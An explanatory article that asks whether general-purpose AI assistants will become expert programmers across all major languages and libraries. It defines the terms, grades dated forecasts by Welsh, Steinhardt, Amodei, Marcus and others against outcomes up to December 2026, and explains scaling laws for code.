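# Will general-purpose AI assistants become expert programmers in every major language and library?

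## What exactly is predicted, and what would count as coming true?

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft documents and write computer programs. Since 2022 some forecasters have predicted that these assistants would soon program at expert level in every major language and with every major library, faster and more cheaply than people do. That prediction contains several claims, which could come true at different times or not at all. It also uses two words, "major" and "expert", that have no agreed meaning.

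### Languages, libraries and the models that learn them

A programming language is a notation with strict rules for writing instructions to a computer. Python, JavaScript, Java and C are among the most common, and most of the others have few users. Programmers rarely write a whole program from scratch and instead rely on libraries, which are reusable code that programs can call. For example, pandas is a Python library for working with tables of data. Programmers usually share a library as a package in a public registry, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python or npm for JavaScript, and anyone can then install it with one command.

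To use a library, a programmer needs to know its API (application programming interface), which consists of the functions it offers, the parameters they take and the rules for combining them. In pandas, for example, the function read_csv loads a file into a table. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone that it is called read_csv and not load_csv. A programmer has to remember or look up that name and thousands of others.

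APIs also change. Each release of a package has a version number, usually in three parts such as 1.2.3, and by a common convention an increase in the first part means that older code may break. For example, pandas users could add rows to a table with a method named append until version 2.0 removed it in 2023. Programs that still call it stop with an error. In March 2026 PyPI held 8.2 million versions of 736,344 packages, according to *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), a blog post by piwheels, a project that builds Python packages for small Raspberry Pi computers. About 52% of those version numbers began with 0, which means the author does not yet consider the package stable.

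An assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing, including public source code, documentation and programmers' questions and answers. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and training adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to make the actual continuation more probable. Training reinforces a function name many times if it occurs in a million files but very little if it occurs in only three, so when the model needs a rare function, it may produce a name that looks right but does not exist.

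Developers then train the model to follow instructions. Many also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, rewarding the model when its solution passes an automatic check, such as a suite of tests. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Brian Fox, co-founder of the software security company Sonatype, describes one consequence in the foreword to its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026): a model without information on which versions exist "predicts and fills in the blank", and so recommends upgrades to versions that nobody ever released.

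The simplest assistant answers only from what it learned in training, and the user has to run the code to find out whether it works. A coding agent also has tools to read a project's files, search documentation, run commands and tests, and revise its work over many steps. If it guesses a wrong function name, such as load_csv, it gets an error message within a second and can look up the right name in the library's source code. Memory therefore matters less for an agent than for a chat assistant, although code that runs without an error can still be wrong.

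### Why breadth matters to programmers

In January 2024 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, published an essay on programming with language models. He argued that twenty or thirty years earlier, an expert could do more or less everything with a couple of languages, the classic algorithms and "those ten fundamental libraries". Languages, libraries and frameworks (large libraries that dictate a program's overall structure) then multiplied rapidly, and he considered much of the added complexity needless. He wrote that under those conditions "an idiot who knows everything", meaning a language model, "is a precious ally".

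Much of the help antirez got was of this sort. He had run machine-learning experiments for at least a year in Keras, a library for building neural networks, before he switched to PyTorch, a rival library. He already understood the concepts and did not want to work through PyTorch's documentation. Once he could say clearly what he wanted, the models wrote the code. Another time he needed to reach a Bluetooth device through Apple's API in Objective-C, a language he had last written ten years before. He thinks he could have written the program without ChatGPT, but he would not have tried, because it was not worth the effort. The convoluted methods of some libraries seem like "junk knowledge" to him, and he was glad to stop learning them.

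In C, his own specialty, the same models were little use to him except as more convenient documentation. He gave GPT-4 the code that unpacks a compressed data format, but it could not explain how the format arranged its bits, so he worked it out on paper. He expected this failure to disappear within months, and his judgment about C applies to the models of early 2024. The essay still shows that a model can cover many languages and libraries without being an expert programmer. The models he used had wide recall but weak reasoning, and expert programming requires strong reasoning as well as wide recall.

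### Six claims in one

| Part | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: every major language and library | Similar results across a list drawn up in advance, less popular entries included | A language or library on the list where results fall far below those for Python |
| Level: expert | Specialists rate the work as equal to their own | Specialists reject the work or have to redo it |
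| Generality: one assistant | The product that answers everyday questions also does the programming | Only a specialised tool reaches the required level |
| Speed | Less time from request to accepted code than an expert needs | Checking and repair use up the time saved |
| Cost | Fees, computing and human review together come to less than an expert's pay for the task | The full bill is higher, or is lower only when it leaves out review |
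| Deadline | The other five parts hold on the date in the forecast | Any of them fails on that date |

The full prediction fails if any part of it fails. No human programmer would pass the test if "every" were taken literally, since nobody specializes in more than a handful of languages and libraries. The fair comparison is with a group of specialists, each working in the languages and libraries they know best.

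The requirement that the assistant be general-purpose has become easier to meet since the first forecasts, because companies now offer the same model as both a chat assistant and a coding agent. A model trained for a single language would not count, however good it was. Speed should be measured up to the point where somebody accepts the result, since models were always expected to generate code quickly and now write a page in seconds. Cost should include failed attempts and the reviewer's hours. The date should be judged separately, because a forecast that misses its deadline is wrong even if its other parts come true a year later.

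### What counts as a major library

A literal reading of "all libraries" is unworkable because there are too many. PyPI's counter stood at 941,507 projects in late 2026. Li, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual*, collected 3,749,794 packages from npm in January 2026, and 6,080,775 across six registries. Sonatype's cumulative npm total for 2025 is 5.59 million, about 50% higher than their npm count, probably because it includes packages that have since disappeared. PyPI also gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, or over 350 a day (PyPI, 2025).

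The registries are also incomplete. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) covered 39,841 packages that appeared in about 800,000 Python script files and found only 46% of them on PyPI. Some of the rest are presumably parts of the projects themselves, but companies also keep private libraries that no public registry lists.

Most registered packages are rarely downloaded. In a random sample of 997 recently updated npm packages, 28.4% had no downloads in the preceding month (*A Difference Without a Distinction*, 2026). On PyPI, the median package gets 35 downloads a month and the most downloaded gets 1.77 billion, according to the *PyPI Download Statistics Dataset*. A sensible definition of "major" has to take use into account, and how it does so can change whether the prediction counts as true.

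Suppose use is proportional to 1/rank, so the second most popular of 500,000 packages gets half as much use as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. The top *n* packages then get H(*n*)/H(500,000) of all use, where H(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, or roughly ln *n* + 0.577. The share for the top 1,000 is 7.49/13.70, or about 55%.

| Top packages | Share of packages | Share of use |
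|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 88% |

An assistant that was expert in the top 1,000 packages and useless with the rest would cover only 0.2% of packages, so the prediction would fail badly if every package counted equally. Weighted by use, the assistant would cover about 55%, though reaching 90% would take about 127,000 packages. Coverage is lower if we count only projects where the assistant is expert in every library. If a project drew five libraries at random in proportion to their use, the chance that all five were in the top 1,000 would be 0.55 to the fifth power, or about 5%. The chance is higher for real projects, because popular libraries tend to appear together.

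The 1/rank pattern is called Zipf's law, and Mészáros and Wachs (2024), in *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, offer an explanation of why software follows it. They extracted library imports from millions of posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in 12 languages over about 15 years. In every language, new libraries appeared more and more slowly relative to the number of posts, so use became concentrated in the established ones. According to the paper's introduction, the top 10% of Python libraries account for about 80% of imports, close to the 83% that 1/rank gives over 500,000 packages. A figure caption puts the share of the top 7% at 90%, which is inconsistent with the first number, but both show that use is heavily concentrated.

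Downloads are even more lopsided. *Python Package Installation Analysis* (2024) found that 507 packages, about 0.1% of the total, made up 80% of installs in PyPI's public data for May 2024. If installs were proportional to 1/rank, those packages would have made up about half. But downloads are a poor measure of what programmers write. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists inaccuracy as one reason PyPI does not display download counts. Automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly, and some of the most downloaded packages, such as botocore and urllib3, are mostly installed because other packages need them, while few programmers call them directly.

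Counting how many other projects depend on a package avoids part of this problem. In *Critical Open Source Packages*, the package index ecosyste.ms defines critical packages as those that account for 80% of downloads or of dependent repositories in their ecosystem. By May 2026 its list had 523 entries for PyPI, according to *showing our work* (2026), a post by the index's operator. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) ranks packages by how far a change in their upkeep would spread to others. The top 730 account for 80% of the total effect. Both methods identify several hundred important Python packages, but only 333 appear on both lists. A forecast about "all major libraries" can be tested if someone fixes such a list before looking at the results.

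"Major language" is also vague, though less so. Mészáros and Wachs chose 12 languages by number of Stack Overflow posts, and their list includes Perl and Objective-C but not C or Go.

### What counts as an expert

The weakest definition of expert code is code that passes tests. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. The usual score is the pass rate (pass@1), the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt. Most of the evidence takes this form because such scores are easy to produce and repeat. But a test catches only the errors its author thought of. Scores are also too high when the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination.

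A program can pass a test and still miss its specification, as an example in antirez's essay shows. He asked GPT-4 for a Bloom filter in C that would hold 100,000 items with a false positive rate of at most 5%. A Bloom filter is a compact structure that records which items belong to a set, but it sometimes gives a false positive, reporting an item that nobody added. GPT-4's program gave the filter a suitable size, about 624,000 bits, and included a formula that called for four hash functions (functions that turn an item into a position in the filter), but it used only two, which were nearly alike. By the standard formula, even two fully independent functions would give about 7.5% false positives, so the program misses the specification. Its built-in example doesn't reveal this, because it only adds one string and looks it up again, which succeeds however bad the hash functions are.

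A stricter definition requires code that a maintainer would accept. Maintainers are responsible for a project and review proposed changes before merging them. They look for duplicated logic, security holes and departures from the project's conventions, and consider whether anyone will understand the code in two years. A change can pass every test and still fail on these grounds. Reviews take time and maintainers' judgments differ, so studies that use this definition are smaller.

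The most demanding definition requires an AI system to match a specialist in the particular library. A person with long experience of the library and the AI system do the same task with the same access to documentation, and a judge compares the results without knowing which is which. A specialist knows which functions to avoid, which defaults are dangerous and when the library is the wrong choice. This definition fits the word "expert" best, but it is the hardest to apply to the many libraries that have few users, because for some of them the only available specialist is the library's author.

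## Who predicted it, and how have the dated predictions fared?

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, asked ChatGPT for Eiffel programs within weeks of its release in November 2022, and they did not compile. ChatGPT wrote "do" where an Eiffel loop needs "loop", and it also got the syntax for enumerated types wrong. Meyer wrote in *What Do ChatGPT and AI-based Automatic Program Generation Mean for the Future*, "These bugs do not matter; the tool will learn." Apart from the syntax, ChatGPT's program for computing edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one word into another) was essentially right, and it even followed Eiffel's style rules for comments. Meyer saw no particular restriction on the choice of language, as long as a description of it and enough examples existed somewhere.

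That is an early statement of the breadth claim and the condition it depends on. Like many early forecasts, it has no date, but it is clearly about ability. Several of the best-known predictions are instead about the share of code that AI writes or the number of programmers who still have jobs, and news reports often confuse the three.

### "The end of programming"

Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor who had also worked at Google and Apple, published the opinion piece "The End of Programming" in early 2023. Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* later recounted that it described programmers as dinosaurs waiting for the meteor to hit. Welsh expected trained AI systems to replace most human-written software. Skill with libraries would then hardly matter, because there would be little code left to write. So far, companies have instead used the models mostly to produce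 more ordinary code.

In a talk that February, Welsh made a narrower forecast about GitHub Copilot, a tool launched in 2021 that suggests code as a programmer types. According to The New Stack's *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023), he saw no reason why Copilot would not, "in a year or two, or maybe three", reach the point where the user types a few lines at the top of a file and it "just writes the rest". This came true early, when researchers testing GPT-4 that spring got a working 400-line 3D game from a single request. But the forecast was easy to meet, because Welsh set no standard for the code and expected human reviewers to keep checking it. The New Stack's summary, that programming would end within three years, is much stronger than what he said about Copilot.

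Welsh (2023), in *Large language models and the end of programming*, also compared the cost of a human engineer with that of an AI. For the human, he took a salary of $220,000, added $92,000 for benefits, taxes and perks, and divided by 260 working days to get $1,200 a day. For the AI, he assumed 100 finished lines a day, 10 tokens per line (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. He got $0.12 a day, but 100 lines come to 1,000 tokens, which would cost $0.02. More importantly, his estimate covers only typing the final version. It leaves out reading the existing code, failed attempts and even the "human code reviewer" on his own slide of the future software team. Another slide gave the dates of computer science as 1959–2030, but this seems to be a joke, so it is not graded here. Welsh had a commercial interest in these claims because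 he headed Fixie, a startup that sold a way to build software with language models.

Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, predicted in 2023 that "there will be no programmers in five years." The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* reports that he also said AI generated 41% of the code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. He repeated the prediction at Goldman Sachs, where he pointed out that ChatGPT could pass Google's exam for a high-level software engineer even though it wasn't specialized for programming. These observations don't establish his conclusion, because the share of code AI generates doesn't measure how much of a programmer's work it can do, and an exam covers only a small part of that work. The forecast runs until 2028, and many programmers are still working.

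Industry analyst Joe McKendrick titled his reply to Welsh "It's the end of programming as we know it — again" and listed earlier technologies that were supposed to automate programming or hand it to users, according to Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again*. Meyer gives the older example of COBOL, a business language whose promoters presented it as a way to do without programmers. Technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues similarly in the Communications of the ACM article that each earlier wave made some skills obsolete, but there were soon more programmers than ever. This is a good argument against forecasts about jobs, but a weaker one against forecasts about ability, because language models can turn a sentence of English into a working program, which COBOL could not do.

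Meyer's own doubts were about ability. He told ChatGPT that a function gives 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 for the inputs 0 to 5, then added that it gives 35 for 6. ChatGPT still answered with the square function, even listing 36 for 6 in its usage examples. When he complained, it treated 6 as a special case, and when he complained about the style, it invented an ingenious formula that didn't match all the data. He thought ChatGPT's ignorance of Eiffel's syntax would be temporary, but that "almost right" programs were an essential limitation of systems that infer from statistics. He expected errors to become rarer but never disappear, so he predicted a revival of precise specification and verification.

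Coding agents have weakened this argument, since an agent can run its program and fix whatever fails, but somebody still has to write the tests or state what the program should do. A test suite that checked only the inputs 0 to 5 would pass the square function. Meyer set no deadline for any of this, and neither did Yegor Bugayenko, head of the software management company Zerocracy. His *How Soon Will AI Start Firing Programmers?* lists 16 tasks that AI will take over, from filing bug reports to appraising programmers' performance, and says only that the later items are further off. AI tools now do several of these tasks, but because the list has no dates, no result could show that it was wrong.

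### Steinhardt's extrapolation to 2030

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published "What will GPT-2030 look like?" in June 2023. It is the most careful of the early forecasts because he explained his method and gave numbers and ranges. He thought AI kept surprising people because they made zeroth-order forecasts, in which they looked at the best current system and added whatever improvements felt reasonable. He recommended first-order forecasting, which means measuring how fast performance has been rising, extending that trend, and adjusting for reasons it might speed up or slow down.

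The terms "zeroth-order" and "first-order" come from calculus. If *f* is performance today and *r* is the yearly rate of improvement, a zeroth-order forecast for *h* years ahead stays close to *f*, while a first-order forecast is *f* + *rh*. The two hardly differ over a few months, but over seven years *rh* can be larger than *f*.

Steinhardt based his programming forecast on several earlier results. GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on LeetCode interview problems published after its training data ended. It did less well on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but AlphaCode, a specialized system, matched the median competitor there. The hardest of his benchmarks was APPS, which Steinhardt had helped create. It contains 10,000 problems from programming websites at three levels (introductory, interview and competition). A Python program solves a problem only if it gives the right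 output on every test. AlphaCode had scored 7.8%, and a newer system called Parsel had reached 25.5%.

If we treat those two scores as a year apart, the gain is about 18 points a year. At that rate, scores would reach 80% about three years later, around the beginning of 2026. This estimate is crude, since both systems generated many candidate programs per problem. Steinhardt instead cited Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Its median date for 80% was in 2027. He thought a score that high would beat all but the very best humans.

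That question is still officially unanswered. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) covers problems solved on the first try and can stay open until 2081. In July 2025 its 140 forecasters had a median of 5 April 2027, and the middle half of their distribution ran from April 2027 to November 2029. The page for another Metaculus question, RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024), shows that the median had moved to 26 May 2027 by October. Only one more person had made a forecast in the meantime, so the change probably reflects neglect more than new evidence. Metaculus (2022) also opened an easier question, on the best first-try score for the introductory APPS problems. It was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

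AI developers have largely stopped reporting APPS scores, which would explain the delay. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a very hard contest for school students. So the ability that the 80% question was meant to detect has probably arrived ahead of the median, even though nobody has published a qualifying score. Forecasters did better over a shorter period, when they gave an AI a 1% chance of winning a Codeforces contest during 2024 and none did.

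Steinhardt expected the models of 2030 to be superhuman at coding. He also forecast their speed in words per minute, taking human thought to run at about 380. In April 2023 GPT-4 produced 370 words per minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo about 1,200. His median forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed, and his middle 50% range was 0.5 to 20 times.

Steinhardt calculated that users could get much faster output by paying more. Suppose that 125 copies of a model run side by side. Running one copy on all their chips would make it 25 times faster, but total output would fall to a fifth, so each word would cost five times as much. A model that already worked at 5 times human speed would then work at 125 times. In general, cutting total output by a factor of *k* raises speed by a factor of *k*². This calculation doesn't forecast how quickly AI finishes a job, because a fast model can spend its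 time on a wrong approach. Steinhardt also warned against imagining a "sped-up human", since the model would still fail at some things people find easy.

He saw autonomy as a main bottleneck. Models in 2023 got stuck after writing a few thousand tokens of reasoning. His "very rough" guess was that by 2030 a model could work for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or steer it. At 5 times human speed, a person would have to check on it once every several hours. He expected the largest effects on tasks that a person could split into reliable pieces, or where an automatic check could guide the model.

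A reader replied that the limit would not last, because a model that could work reliably for a day on varied tasks would have learned general skills, such as noticing its own mistakes, and would soon manage weeks and months. So far the evidence favors the reader on one kind of task. In 2026 the research groups Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a benchmark of very long programming tasks. Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one of them in 14 hours for $251. The benchmark's makers think a person would need 2 to 17 weeks (10 to 85 working days) for the same task. This result came about four years before Steinhardt's date, though the hardest tasks remained unsolved.

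Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why such results may not carry over to other work ("SWE" stands for software engineering). When a program is easy to check, an agent can succeed despite poor decisions because it keeps testing and repairing. On many other tasks, poor judgment and unrecognized mistakes hold it back. Steinhardt anticipated this difference with his condition about automatic checks, although his guess of several days was too cautious for work that meets it.

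His forecast does not fully address breadth. LeetCode, Codeforces and APPS consist of self-contained puzzles that a contestant can solve with a language's built-in features. A system could score 100% on all three without being able to use any of the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI.

### What researchers expected, and the "superhuman coder"

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times. In 2016 it asked 352 of them when AI would write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, which sorts a list. The median answer was about eight years, or 2024. ChatGPT could do it in 2022. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being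 able to build a payment processing site from scratch, without human help, by 2028. Both tasks are far easier than becoming an expert in every library, so the surveys mainly show that specialists did not systematically predict progress too early.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, came closer to the full prediction in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. In the scenario, a leading AI company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. To meet the group's definition, the AI must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

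Few other forecasts specify cost. The definition covers every specialty among the company's own researchers, a stricter standard than passing tests. But it covers only code for AI research, so a system could meet it without being good at writing accounting software or using the libraries that biologists use.

In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than its April model had. But in September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, listed the superhuman coder as "on track". That label is provisional, and the site counts a forecast only once it has settled. Four of the five forecasts it had settled by then had missed. However, the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most.

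### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, made one of the four predictions that missed. In March 2025 he said the world was perhaps three to six months from the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all" of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected that programmers would still specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions, and judge whether the design was secure. He said AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but gave no date.

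The first deadline passed in September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, grades the claim "False in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Amodei partly disagrees. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. Most listeners took the forecast to be about the world's code, and in that sense it was wrong. Google had reported in late 2024 that AI wrote about a quarter of its new code, and large companies do not change their habits fast enough to have closed the gap by the deadline.

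Patel made a more basic objection, which was that compilers already write all the lines. A compiler is a program that translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, so by that count programmers have written almost nothing for decades. What matters is how much more they get done. Amodei agreed and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He then described a series of milestones:

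- AI writes 90% of the lines, and later 100%.
- AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and later 100%.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He expected all of these to happen, but thought engineers would still have work after AI could do 100% of today's tasks, because they could move to managing at a higher level. He still described AI writing 100% of lines of code as a separate, later step, only weeks before the end of the twelve months he had given in March 2025.

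At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he had made a forecast about the middle of that series. Rahul M (2026), in *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do*, quotes him saying that "we might be six to twelve months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. The twelve months end in January 2027. He began with "I think… I don't know…", a hedge that most headlines dropped. As evidence, he mentioned engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code and only edit what the model produces, according to Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*. Because those engineers were still editing, the example is better evidence that the model writes the code than that it can do the whole job.

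A few days after the speech, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had said software engineers were six to 12 months from being "obsolete". The report turned his forecast about what a model can do into one about job losses, which he treats as the last and most distant step. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, thought the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026. Companies still employ people under that title, and the deadline is less than four weeks away.

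Anthropic made a broader official prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, including engineering, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this is too soon. Elon Musk made the most sweeping prediction on 31 August 2026, writing that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which would include programming with every library. In 2024 he had predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, a prediction the AI Forecast Ledger lists as a miss.

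Few of these forecasters named a person whose skill the AI had to match, but Taelin, a programmer, named himself. He predicted that by the end of 2025 his company would have an algorithm that proved theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof) as competently as he does. He called this an objective way of saying "codes like Taelin". *2025 in AI predictions* grades his prediction false.

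### Bets against

In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, challenged Elon Musk to a bet on five things that Marcus thought AI would not be able to do in 2029. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake. One was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or talking with a non-expert. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) added that "gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count".

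The same condition is one of ten in a later bet, which Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Under the terms in their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges acceptable to both men decides the outcome. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, and a task may use roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000. Brundage therefore needs a chance of winning above about 91% to come out ahead on average. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

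The outcome will be weak evidence about AI's programming ability. Three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries. Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so it must do at least one of those three even if it becomes a flawless programmer.

The coding condition is also hard to apply. Testing cannot prove that 10,000 lines contain no bugs, and expert programmers do not reliably meet that standard. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a market on the betting site Manifold, called "bug-free" silly and untestable and required only "reasonably" bug-free code. With that change, traders in July 2025 put the chance of success by the end of 2029 at 80%. The clause about libraries is meant to stop an AI from passing by writing a little code on top of other people's work, but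 knowing which libraries to combine is much of the expertise at issue.

Marcus (2026), writing on 2 September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says that AI has solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges have not ruled. His count is also stricter than the one in *2025 in AI predictions*, which says AI could perhaps already pass the reading comprehension task by the end of 2025. The same review credits Marcus with correctly forecasting that no single system would solve more than four of the ten that year.

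### The record so far

Forecasts of what AI could do on short, checkable tasks have mostly come true on time or early, while forecasts about jobs and the share of code written by AI have predicted change too soon. One reason is that a company needs only one success to show that a model can do something, but thousands of organizations must act to change employment or the share of code AI writes. Apart from Musk's, which covers everything digital, none of the dated forecasts requires expertise across many languages and libraries, so the others could all come true without showing whether AI assistants are experts in every major one.

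| Forecast | Deadline | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | | | |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016: readable Python for simple algorithms | 2024 (median) | ChatGPT did it in 2022 | Met early |
| Meyer: ChatGPT will learn Eiffel's syntax | None | Agents can correct syntax errors by running the compiler | Too vague |
| Welsh: Copilot writes the rest of a file | February 2026 | Models write whole programs on request | Met |
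| Taelin: AI proves theorems as well as he does | End of 2025 | It did not at the deadline | Missed |
| Amodei: most or all of software engineers' tasks, end to end | January 2027 | Weeks of work done on easily checked tasks, weaker judgment elsewhere | Open |
| AI 2027: superhuman coder | March 2027 | The forecasters moved their date back in December 2025 | Open |
| Metaculus median, cited by Steinhardt: 80% on competition-level APPS | 2027 | No official score, though AI has won gold in a very hard contest | Open, probably met |
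| Musk: superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | A year remains | Open |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Marcus counts about zero, and the judges have not ruled | Open |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023: a payment site from scratch | 2028 (at least 50% chance) | No agreed test | Open |
| Marcus: no AI reliably writes 10,000 bug-free lines | 2029 | No agreed test for "bug-free" | Open |
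| Steinhardt: superhuman coding, several days of autonomy | 2030 | Autonomy ahead of schedule on easily checked tasks | Open |
| **Share of code** | | | |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic, not across the industry | Missed |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Still a later step in his own account weeks before | Missed |
| **Jobs** | | | |
| Cherny: the title "software engineer" could disappear | End of 2026 | The title is still in use | Open, almost certain to miss |
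| Mostaque: no programmers | 2028 | Programmers still work in large numbers | Open |
| Bugayenko: AI takes over 16 tasks | None | AI tools do several of them | Too vague |

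## How does skill depend on the amount of code to learn from?

The programming puzzles behind Steinhardt's forecast mostly require a language's built-in features, which appear in millions of public files, while a little-used library may appear in a few dozen. How much worse a model is at using that library depends on how quickly models improve with more examples. Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it learned from.

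### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track its progress with a number called the loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these scores over every token in a test text.

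A token's loss is 0.11 if the model gave the right token a 90% chance, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%, so lower is better. After "import pandas as", nearly all programmers write "pd", and a trained model's loss there is close to zero. The loss is much higher where a programmer names a new variable, because many names would work.

Raschka points out that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, although he finds that the two go together surprisingly well. With libraries, a model can have a low loss and still write programs that fail. Suppose it predicts 499 tokens of a 500-token program perfectly but gives the remaining token, a function name, only a 1% chance. Its average loss per token is 4.6/500, or about 0.009, which is excellent. But if it has to write the program from memory, it will almost certainly get the name wrong, and the program will fail.

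### The power law for code

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, measured how the loss falls in seven programming languages separately. They used a standard formula, the Chinchilla scaling law:

*L* = (*N*₀/*N*)ᵃ + (*D*₀/*D*)ᵇ + *L*∞

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | Loss on code that was not in the training data |
| *N* | Size of the model, counted in parameters (its adjustable weights) |
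| *D* | Amount of training data, counted in tokens |
| *N*₀, *D*₀ | Constants that researchers fit to their measurements |
| a, b | Exponents, which set how quickly the loss falls as the model or the data grows |
| *L*∞ | Irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data |

The team fitted a = 0.22, b = 0.69 and *L*∞ = 0.20 for the mixture of languages that worked best in their experiments, using the combined loss on writing and translating code. Doubling the data therefore cuts the data term by 38%, while doubling the model's size cuts the size term by 14%. Each doubling removes the same percentage, so the absolute gains shrink. If the data term starts at 0.40, three successive doublings bring it to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. A language with little public code is still near the start of this curve, where more code helps most.

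For each of seven languages (Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust), the team trained models of ten sizes, from 100 million to 3.1 billion parameters, on six amounts of code, from 2 to 64 billion tokens. All 420 models had the same architecture, so differences between the fitted laws should come from the languages and the code samples.

Python had the highest exponents for both model size and data, and Rust had notably lower ones. As models grow, they therefore keep improving at Python for longer than at Rust. The irreducible loss was lowest for C#, then rose through Java and Rust (about equal), Go, TypeScript and JavaScript to Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order mainly to how strict each language is. C# has a strict type system and fairly uniform conventions, which narrow down what can come next, while Python leaves more room for personal style.

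Irreducible loss includes all the unpredictable choices that don't affect whether code works, such as variable names. If half of all programmers would name a variable "total" and half would name it "result", no model can give the name a programmer actually chose more than a 50% chance on average, although either name works. A language's irreducible loss therefore doesn't measure how well models program in it, and a model can write excellent Python even if the value for Python is high.

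In *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that increasing model size helped more with code than with ordinary language. They had expected the opposite because code is so regular. Code also had a lower irreducible loss, and its loss was still falling steeply as models and data grew. Neither team's results suggest that models had learned all they could from code.

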